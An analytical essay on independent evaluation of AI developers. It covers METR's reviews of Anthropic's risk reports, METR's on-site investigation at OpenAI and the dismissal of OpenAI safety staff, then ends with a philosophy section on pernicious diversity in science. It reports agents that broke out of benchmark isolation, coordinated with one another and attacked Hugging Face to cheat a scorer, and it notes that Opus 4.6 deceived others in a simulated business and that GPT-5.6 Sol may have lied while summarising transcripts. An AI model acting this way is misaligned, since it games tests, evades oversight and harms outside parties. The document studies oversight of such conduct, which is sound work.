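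Of the 16 employees, three originally thought a replacement likely within three months, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers, but by May it had learned from Anthropic that one of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted that person as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different". The accurate result was 15 employees below 50%, most of them without any follow-up, and one unknown.

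METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But contacting only the worried employees can bias a result even without pressure. Suppose that two of the five had misread the question, and so had two of the 11 who gave reassuring answers. The correct number of worried employees would still be five, but checking only the original five would give a count of three, because nobody would find the two mistakes among the reassuring answers.

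METR also objected to the reasoning that followed the survey, arguing that AI that did all the engineering, experiments and analysis could greatly speed up progress and create the same dangers even if humans still chose the direction of research. METR thought AI research was probably an early indicator for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to support this with evidence. METR had not investigated this deeply itself because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

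METR published one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that accounted for the revisions METR expected Anthropic to make. Comparing the two reviews shows which criticisms Anthropic took up.

| METR's objection | Severity | In the updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no" | Significant | Removed |
| Anthropic left out that the survey assumed only "modest" software improvements | Minor | Removed |
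| The lowest survey answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | Kept |
| Employees may judge AI's effect on their work poorly | Significant | Kept |
| Partial automation could also be dangerous | Significant | Kept |
| Anthropic gave no argument for treating AI research as an early indicator | Significant | Kept |
| Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers | Minor | Kept |
| The survey's title and wording suggested a reassuring answer | Minor | Kept |
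| Only 16 people took part | Minor | Kept |

The two objections that disappeared were ones Anthropic could settle by changing a few words. Correcting the survey result was worthwhile, since readers could not otherwise have discovered the missing answer. But all seven objections about the strength of the survey or the argument remained, and METR reached the same conclusion in both versions. METR wrote the updated review before seeing the final changes. It advised readers to rely on the original and promised another review if the published revisions changed its opinion.

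METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and nobody had credibly reported such automation in months of public use. Without this evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Most of those months came after Anthropic published its conclusion in February, so Anthropic was right about the risk but had not yet shown it when it published. A developer deciding about a new model cannot wait for months of public use. By the time of METR's review, Anthropic already had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the report did not cover.

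### Agreeing that risk is low for a different reason

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR responded that October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a fairly light review based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages but did neither.

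METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

These judgements are consistent. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be capable of causing it, and to get past the safeguards. The risk is the product of the three probabilities, so it is small if any one of them is tiny. The figures below are invented.

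| | Model is misaligned | Model is capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk if capability rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5% | 10% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| Reviewer | 50% | 0.2% | 50% | 0.05% | 12.5% |

Anthropic and METR give the same estimate for the current model, but METR's estimate for a much more capable model is 50 times Anthropic's. If METR had reported only that it agreed with Anthropic, readers would not have known that the two might disagree about the next model.

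METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If those methods would produce a verdict of "low" nine times out of ten even when the risk was high, that verdict would raise the odds that the risk is low by a factor of at most about 1.1.

In 2025, METR relied partly on withheld details when it agreed that the verdict also covered a newer model, Opus 4.1, but it thought Anthropic was right to withhold them. In March 2026, it judged that the withheld passages had little influence on its conclusions. This time, examples that appeared only in the internal report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore tend to trust the monitoring too much, without knowing by how much. METR's warning partly corrects this, but readers can't check the examples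 behind it.

One of METR's earlier criticisms reappears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also accepts that its ways of measuring the problem are imperfect. METR had pressed this point in March, though Anthropic's researchers might have reached it independently. The August report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, an odd choice of reviewer because the assessment concerns whether Claude itself can be trusted.

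### Acceleration without full automation

In November 2026, METR returned to its objection that partial automation could be dangerous. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed employees and studied internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities around twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

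METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accompanied the assessment. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought these models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read Anthropic's policy and the findings as showing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed. Days after METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without declaring that it had reached the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objected to this decision.

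Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. A company that wanted only to protect its business would have redacted much the same material, but the safety argument is serious, and METR would probably give it weight too.

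### Different interests, similar values

Anthropic sells the models that METR reviews, and METR takes no payment for its reviews, so the two have different interests. Their values are more alike. Both think an AI catastrophe is a serious possibility and worth a great deal of effort to prevent. Their social circles also overlap. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from such work under the independence standards that apply to accountants.

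Social ties might make a reviewer reluctant to embarrass friends, and shared values might keep a reviewer from noticing an assumption at all. The reviews show little sign of reluctance, since METR repeatedly said in public that Anthropic's reasoning was inadequate. Shared assumptions are harder to rule out, because METR and Anthropic argued about what 16 employees could know and whether a test was sensitive enough, but hardly at all about which outcomes would be bad. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed even with the criticisms in the 2025 reviews.

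A critic with very different values doesn't automatically do better. *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, attacks METR's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible for people anywhere. It complains that the movement puts a "global good" above individuals and communities, and calls fears of AI catastrophe "manufactured". This is a real difference in values, but the article identifies no mistake in any of METR's reviews and infers a common agenda mostly from who has worked or lived with whom.

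### What an AI ethics reviewer might ask

Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, intrusive surveillance and bad working conditions. The AI safety researchers who write and review these risk reports focus on severe harms from more capable systems. Some people work on both, but the two groups often ask different questions about the same model.

METR's list of misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 is a good example. The model was overeager when operating a computer, deceived others in a simulated vending business, and tended to acquire access keys for software services. METR considered this behaviour fairly minor in itself and used it as evidence about whether Anthropic's tests might have missed something worse. An AI ethics researcher might ask who loses money when a model deceives a supplier in a real business, how often this happens, and whether the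 victim has any way to complain. Those questions would matter even if Anthropic's case and METR's verdict stayed the same.

The reports also leave some questions out. METR noted in 2025 that Anthropic's sabotage report did not aim to cover other harms, such as politically biased content. That scope is reasonable, but a reader who sees only that METR agreed that "risk is low" could easily think the phrase covers more than sabotage. The August 2026 report also has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's two reviews covered the sections on misalignment and automated research, but someone worried about the power of large technology companies would probably have started with the section on benefits.

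### Why shared concern can help

The best defence of METR is that people who share a concern know what to check. A reviewer needs expertise to see why training pressure on a chain of thought matters, and some worry about sabotage to press for details after a reassuring answer. A reviewer who thought AI sabotage was fanciful might have accepted at once that the risk was "very low", having believed it before reading the report. METR also believed the risk was low, but still asked for a survey that could distinguish 45% from 1%, which someone who sets C near 1 would have had little reason to do.

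This defence is convincing for the questions METR asked, but the shared concern mostly improves criticism of understated danger. METR's objections are largely of that kind, and very few are about whether Anthropic had overstated the danger. Reviewers who cared most about getting useful models to patients or small businesses might have looked harder for exaggerated threats or for precautions whose drawbacks outweighed their benefits. They would need enough technical knowledge to make the case, as METR did.

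Anthropic could find out how much METR's outlook limits its reviews by giving the same unredacted report to a second team with similar technical skill and different priorities. Each team would list its objections before seeing the other's draft or Anthropic's internal review. If the lists were nearly the same, the overlap in values between METR and Anthropic would matter less than critics fear. If the second team raised significant objections that METR had missed, Anthropic would have to answer those as well.

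## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: independence, access and response

METR wrote most of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from documents and answers that Anthropic sent it. In the summer of 2026, two METR staff members went into OpenAI's offices to investigate an incident. They learned a great deal, but OpenAI largely set the terms. About five weeks after they published their findings, OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had been their main technical contact.

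### Six days on site

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into software through a specific flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for clues about how the benchmark's scorer worked so they could cheat it.

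The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outsiders investigating such an incident to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR published these proposals on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR then spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who worked under contract to METR.

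OpenAI gave the outside evaluators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The evaluators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not retrieve it themselves. They also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, though OpenAI said its researchers could not use it either.

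An evaluator can refuse a company's money and still depend on its products. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and nobody could have read them all in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, had also supplied about 5% of the attackers. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that Sol had lied.

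The investigation improved as METR raised objections. The original plan was for two days on site, and OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and noted what was missing, OpenAI invited the team back twice and added 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR revised its report substantially. This was uptake in Longino's sense, prompted by a complaint about method that didn't depend on anyone's values.

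METR had less influence over the questions. The agreement listed seven, including one OpenAI had requested, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. A company under investigation could use such a question to shift the blame, but the answer was informative. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, which gave many agents a reason to look for a way to cheat. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. METR's report therefore describes in detail what the agents did that week but does not assess whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

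OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated on the report's first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted. A reader commenting on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that America's National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating crashes.

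OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking its claims. Readers have to compare the two reports to find where OpenAI and METR differ.

### Three dismissals

In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. In a four-page letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking anything and warned that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

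Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he heard that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for her work and ignored her request to remove it. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately.

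OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three dismissed employees had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In a memo, one of its research leaders "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations to bring in outside auditors, keep advanced models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let staff talk openly with outside safety researchers.

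A Wall Street Journal story, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gave more details later in October. On 1 September The Information had reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security staff looked for the source of the leak and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with an outside researcher. Balesni said the investigators suspected Greenblatt was the leaker. Greenblatt denies being a source for The Information's report. OpenAI said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's email access in itself.

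The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI had not specified what information the three mishandled, but an employer can have legal reasons for keeping quiet about a dismissal. The disappearing messages might have supported either side. OpenAI's agreement with the letter is also weak evidence. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company would have expressed support for those recommendations whether or not it meant it.

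According to its *Updates*, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents on 22 October. One METR employee and one Redwood employee ran the test and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had therefore not stopped working with METR, though the test may have begun before the dismissals. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. METR has also hired Greenblatt.

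Whoever is right, the dismissals could make outside evaluation harder. An outsider who spends six days in a company depends on staff to explain what a dataset leaves out. Those staff now know that colleagues lost their jobs after contact with outsiders, but not exactly which rule they broke. Korbak reported that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties. The letter from the three therefore also asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do that without conceding anything about their case.

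### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

Two weeks before the dismissals became public, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). An embedded evaluator is an outsider who gets access to a developer's systems, records and staff comparable to that of its senior employees. The heads of several AI companies had just endorsed the idea, and the signatories wanted to specify what would make it credible. The table compares their five conditions with METR's terms at OpenAI. The letter came out three weeks after METR's report, so OpenAI had not broken any agreed rule.

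| What the signatories ask for | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Evaluators that the company doesn't own, govern or reward for their findings, and that keep full editorial control | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models; OpenAI commented on drafts and could redact them |
| Several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, free to report where conclusions differ | One team, with two members from METR and one from Redwood, and one report |
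| Open methods, findings and terms, with time-limited redactions for a few specified reasons | Open scope and terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Its own funding, but future access at OpenAI's discretion |
| The access of senior staff who assess similar risks, and candid one-to-one conversations | Data on request and conversations with staff, but no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |

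The protection from retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. This is a serious gap, because an evaluator's right to candid conversations with employees is of little use if those employees could lose their jobs for talking.

The signatories mention AEF-1, a standard that defines terms for evaluations, as an example of how to codify such conditions. "Independent" and "good access" are hard to check because a company can apply either phrase to almost any arrangement. With written terms, readers can ask narrower questions, such as who paid, what the evaluator could see and who could remove text, and compare the answers across reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which the letter cites as an early use of AEF-1, answers several of these questions. It gives the assessment dates, lists the access that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI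 provided, and states whether any of them removed information that mattered to the conclusions.

If METR writes that the redactions were unimportant, the company's staff can confirm it, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what is important. The condition on differing viewpoints would help here, because a second evaluator who had seen the full text and cared about different things could disagree in public.

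### When two evaluators answer the same question

That condition comes closest to Longino's view. It calls for "differing viewpoints" as well as expertise, and for companies to let evaluators report how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. Most evaluation reports give a single verdict, and readers cannot tell whether it was unanimous.

The condition could still produce very little disagreement. The signatories suggest embedding several organisations "across a range of priority risk areas", each with deep technical expertise in its own. Suppose a company embeds four organisations and assigns one each to biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and mental health. Only one organisation would assess each risk, so no two could disagree about the same question. If the company instead assigned two organisations to biological weapons and two to loss of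 control, it would cover half as many risks but could learn whether the verdict on either risk depended on which organisation assessed it.

Both goals matter, and a company with limited office space and staff time has to balance them. Overlap is probably most valuable where the evidence is thin and the conclusions depend heavily on the evaluators' assumptions, as with the survey of 16 employees that METR and Anthropic argued over. It is less useful for a test with a clear pass mark. The letter gives no guidance on this choice, so a company could embed many organisations and never find out whether any two of them disagree.

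The letter's signatories show that people with different priorities can agree on procedure. They include Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency. These three would probably choose different tests. Some other signatories lead organisations that evaluate AI models and may gain work from the proposal, but this financial interest is no reason to dismiss conditions that would also restrict their own conduct.

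### What a critic stands to lose

METR can criticise companies without worrying about its income. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Few other evaluators are as financially secure. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that charitable funding is too unpredictable to support the field, and proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund. A company could not then punish a particular critic by withholding a fee, though the companies would still collectively fund the evaluators.

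Access is harder to replace than money. In a footnote to its OpenAI report, METR disclosed that it depends on good relationships with companies and had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions.

A small calculation shows how strong that pressure can be on an evaluator with no interest in money. Suppose that publishing a damaging finding in full does one unit of good, and that the evaluator expects to carry out 20 equally useful investigations if the company keeps letting it in. If full publication has a probability q of ending that access, the expected loss is 20q. Publishing in full does more good than staying silent only if

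20q < 1, or q < 5%.

Softening the report is even easier to justify. If a gentler version keeps 90% of the value and avoids the risk, publishing in full adds only 0.1 units. Publishing in full is then worthwhile only if 20q < 0.1, so q must be below 0.5%. An evaluator could have good reasons to soften every report, and readers would then never see an unsoftened one.

METR evidently didn't soften its main findings about OpenAI very much. The Wall Street Journal credited METR's report with laying the groundwork for the "first great national panic over AI safety". But readers cannot know how the judgement calls affected the report. Guaranteeing evaluators future access would help more than appealing to their courage, because it would make them less likely to lose access for publishing criticism.

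Confidentiality adds to the pressure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers can take it into account. But a communications team exists to protect a company's reputation, so a list of the secrets that need protecting would be a better safeguard than the team's approval.

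Government evaluators can also lose access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, though the two had worked together on earlier models.

### How often companies respond in public

An evaluator with excellent access may still change nothing. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that pre-release tests achieve little if a company has no obligation to listen. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to measure how often companies listen.

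Casper and his colleagues collected 449 reports on leading AI systems that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in the reports, then narrowed these down.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, with a possible safety hazard | 211 |
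| Findings that also met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate and public company response | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 (86%) |

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly attribute it to the evaluator's finding.

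The 86% may include problems that companies fixed quietly, so it is not the share they ignored. Companies have reasons to keep fixes quiet, such as not wanting to alert attackers to a weakness or invite lawsuits. Evaluators under non-disclosure agreements may also report a flaw privately and see it fixed before they publish anything. However, for fewer than half of the 179 findings to remain unaddressed, companies would need to have secretly fixed at least 65 of the 154, or 42%. That is possible, but outsiders cannot check, which is a large part of the complaint.

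The measure also omits a legitimate kind of response, because a company that takes criticism seriously will sometimes conclude that the critic is wrong. A developer that published a careful rebuttal and changed nothing would still be counted among the 154. Conversely, a company could be counted as having acted if it announced a specific safeguard that does not work. The figures show how often companies publicly acted on a finding, which is more useful than a count of polite replies, but they do not measure whether criticism made anyone safer.

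Value judgments shaped the coding before anyone looked for a response. A finding counted as a safety hazard only if it could be one under developers' own published safety frameworks. Companies will find the result harder to dismiss because they chose those standards. But a finding about a harm the frameworks leave out, such as biased advice on benefits claims, might not be among the 211, however serious it was. The study therefore can't show whether companies respond better or worse to critics whose priorities differ from their own.

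Casper had also signed the letter on embedded evaluators, so he had already argued for stronger outside scrutiny. That doesn't undermine the counts, and his team set its criteria for significant risk in advance. But deciding whether a response is "proportionate" takes judgement, and a coder who opposed new rules for AI companies might have accepted some responses that the team rejected. Having such a person repeat the coding would show how much the 86% depends on who applies the criteria.

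Policymakers did little more than the companies. Casper and his colleagues documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. Drawing on a comparison with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, they recommended formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and verifying the fix. A company could still reject a finding, but it would have to give its reasons. A confidential record would also let an inspector count fixes that the company had not made public.

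### The case for keeping some things secret

The companies have a reasonable case for limiting what outsiders see and publish. Frontier Model Forum (2025), which speaks for leading developers, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate" and to complement a company's own work. Assessors can confirm a developer's claims, apply different methods or supply missing expertise, and few of these tasks require access to everything. Giving more people access to a company's most valuable designs raises the risk of leaks, which competitors or hostile governments could exploit. A rival that copied a powerful design without its safeguards could make everyone less safe.

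Evaluators are also attractive targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a small nonprofit can hardly defend itself as well as a large developer. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. They disagreed about how to weigh the risk of a leak against the risk of missing a danger, and neither concern was unreasonable.

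Critics accept much of this. The signatories of the September letter would allow redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. They object to open-ended control and want each redaction to have one of those reasons and an expiry date. Under that rule, OpenAI could probably still have withheld some of the agents' reasoning from METR's report for a limited time, but it could not have removed a passage just because it was embarrassing.

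In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, internal tools and systems, but told employees not to share certain information, including model architectures, because of the high risk of leaks. Secrecy about architectures is particularly awkward because they were what worried the three researchers at OpenAI, who feared that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That would deprive investigators of the evidence that METR relied on in the Hugging Face case. An evaluator can partly test for this from the outside by checking whether a model's written reasoning explains what it does. But an outsider who learns of a new architecture only after the company has built a product around it has little chance of changing the decision to use it.

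A narrower disclosure might satisfy both sides. The company could tell an evaluator how much reasoning a planned design would leave unwritten, without revealing how the design works. The evaluator would have to trust that description or find an employee who feels safe confirming it.

### Independent evaluators with the same priorities

A developer's outside evaluators can be independent and still share the same values. Five organisations could all refuse the developer's money, protect their staff and publish what they like, yet all think that loss of control over AI is the risk that matters most.

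METR and Redwood are separate organisations, but both work on the risks of AI systems that act against human intentions. In their joint investigation at OpenAI, they asked what the agents had done and thought, and how the agents had collaborated and concealed things. These were good questions, and expertise in misaligned AI helped to answer them. Someone mainly concerned with the people affected might have asked whose private files the agents had opened, how soon those people found out and who would pay for the damage. The agreement did not cover the extent of the security breach, so METR could not have pursued most of these questions.

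The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that check a developer's work from those that test the same claims with a different method. A second method can expose a faulty test, but somebody has already decided which claims are worth testing.

The choice of evaluator matters most here, and it is usually the company's. Within about six weeks, Anthropic gave METR an office and withheld a model from a government institute. It may have had good reasons for both, and neither shows that it was avoiding criticism. But a company that selects every evaluator could meet strict rules on payment, publication and access while inviting only organisations whose priorities it shares. A common fund would give the choice to whoever runs it. If its board consisted entirely of people worried about extinction, or entirely of people worried about discrimination, its evaluators could be independent of every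 AI company and still all fail to ask the same questions.

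## Race science and the question of which values to admit

A company whose evaluators all share the same priorities can recruit people with different ones, but it must then decide how different they may be. Longino argues that unfamiliar values help a community notice its hidden assumptions, and that a community must cultivate potential dissenters as well as tolerate them. Racist and sexist values might also help expose hidden assumptions. The philosopher D. Hicks raised this problem in *Is Longino's Conception of Objectivity Feminist?* (2011), using Nazi scientists as the extreme case. In a forthcoming paper, *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks renames it the problem of pernicious diversity, partly because Longino was an early advocate for women and other underrepresented groups in science.

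In *Diversity and Dissent in Science*, Intemann (2011) traces the problem to Longino's neutrality about the content of values. One of her examples is a 1970s experiment in which people sat in a dark room and told the experimenter how to adjust a lighted rod inside a tilted frame until it stood upright. Men did better, and researchers concluded that they had greater spatial ability for biological reasons. But the experimenters were often men, and a woman alone with one in the dark might have felt uneasy or reluctant to keep asking for small corrections. Feminist scientists would have been more likely to notice this. On Longino's account, they help because their values differ from their colleagues', not because feminism is right. Sexists could therefore claim a place in a mostly feminist field, and astronomers would have to include members of the Ku Klux Klan.

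The question of which values to admit has practical consequences in race science. Hicks discusses hereditarianism, the attempt to explain, and thereby justify, racial inequalities by innate biological differences. Such work has appeared regularly in mainstream journals, some of which had hereditarians on their editorial boards as recently as 2018. White supremacists have cited genetics research to justify violence, including the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, New York. The scientific case for hereditarianism is poor, and Hicks cites a 2023 consensus report in which supporters and critics of behavioural genetics all agreed that no current method allows valid comparisons of complex social and behavioural traits between racial groups.

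### Researchers who do not answer criticism

The most common reply to the problem is to require uptake of criticism. People who keep repeating a claim without addressing the objections to it lose their place in the discussion, whatever their politics. Hereditarians, for example, would have to address the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, which was too fast to be genetic.

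This test excludes people for their conduct, judged from the published record of objections and answers. But reading that record takes time and specialist knowledge, and Hicks expects hereditarians to dispute any method of assessing it. They have already disputed how to assess their complaint that a "taboo" keeps their work out of mainstream science. When critics pointed to the many hereditarian papers in mainstream journals, two defenders replied that the amount of public controversy was a better measure. An editor could also abuse the test to exclude an awkward critic by calling all the critic's answers inadequate.

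Intemann thinks the uptake test excludes too little. If all species had appeared at once, as creationists claim, we would expect a uniform layer of fossils. Creationists have responded to its absence by saying that God made it look as though evolution had happened. They have answered the objection and even revised their theory, but their answer treats the Bible as an authority over the evidence.

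Hicks has a different complaint, that the uptake test excludes Nazis for the wrong reason. Our reasons for excluding someone express what we think is wrong with them, and closed-mindedness is not the main thing wrong with a Nazi. This is a convincing point about what we communicate by using the test, but it doesn't show that the test is useless. A journal can still use uptake to decide whose arguments deserve another answer, even if a university has other reasons for not hiring a Nazi.

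### Researchers who deny their colleagues equal authority

The philosopher Kristina Rolin replies that racists and sexists break Longino's condition of tempered equality, since they give some people's arguments less weight because of who they are. The evidence would be how a researcher treats colleagues, such as whether he answers a Black reviewer's objections as carefully as a white reviewer's.

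How many people this excludes depends on what equality means. Under formal equality, everyone has the same chance to take part and is judged on the merits of their work. A hereditarian who judged each colleague's arguments fairly would meet this standard. Relational equality, an idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, requires people to live together as moral equals, without social hierarchies. The same hereditarian might not meet that standard, because his research helps to justify a hierarchy. Hicks finds support for both readings in Longino's books.

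Formal equality is also easy to fake. In *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, Bueter (2024) reports Hicks's 2011 worry that a minority of Nazi scientists could claim to accept the rules while constantly undermining them. A community could require members to accept equality and reasonable disagreement in good faith. But Hicks argued that this would also exclude some feminists, including religious feminists who assign different rights and duties to men and women, and standpoint theorists, who think that oppressed people can understand their oppression better than others do. Bueter would accept excluding feminists who deny people equal standing because of their gender. She would keep the standpoint theorists, because an understanding gained by reflecting on experience can count as a form of competence, which tempered equality allows.

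Bueter's answer works in principle, but a good-faith rule requires someone to judge other people's sincerity. A committee could easily decide that its opponents are insincere.

### Values that are wrong in themselves

Hicks now defends the bluntest reply, that "the problem with Nazis is that they are Nazis". Hicks argues that racist and sexist views are morally odious, and that this is reason enough to marginalise the people who hold them, even if they answer every criticism. The reply also applies to researchers who reject violence but whose work gives violent movements ideological cover. It requires a moral argument for relational equality and, for these researchers, evidence of how people use their work, but it doesn't require settling a dispute about IQ first.

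People disagree, however, about which values are odious. Bueter shares Hicks's commitment to equality but says that feminists' agreement with one another does not justify their values to anyone else. Hicks answers that neutrality is a controversial value too. For example, when the US Supreme Court ended affirmative action in university admissions in 2023, the majority chose formal equality over a more substantive kind. Hicks admits that this sort of answer isn't very compelling. The fact that neutrality is controversial doesn't entitle every group to exclude its opponents.

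The people who apply such a rule may themselves have bad values. In March 2025, a White House executive order criticised a museum exhibit for promoting the view that race is a social construct and not a biological reality. Officials who agreed with the order could use the rule to marginalise geneticists who reject race science, claiming that the geneticists' values were the odious ones. Hicks can rightly say that the officials would be wrong, but a rule for excluding people also has to limit the damage when the wrong people use it. Hicks's best safeguard is to let no single group decide which values are right and to require everyone to defend theirs with evidence and argument.

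Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, argues more broadly that every theory of knowledge excludes somebody, sometimes including people who argue in good faith. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, supporters of the drug hydroxychloroquine resented the preference for randomised trials over anecdotes. Sample asks what authority philosophers have to set such terms for everyone else.

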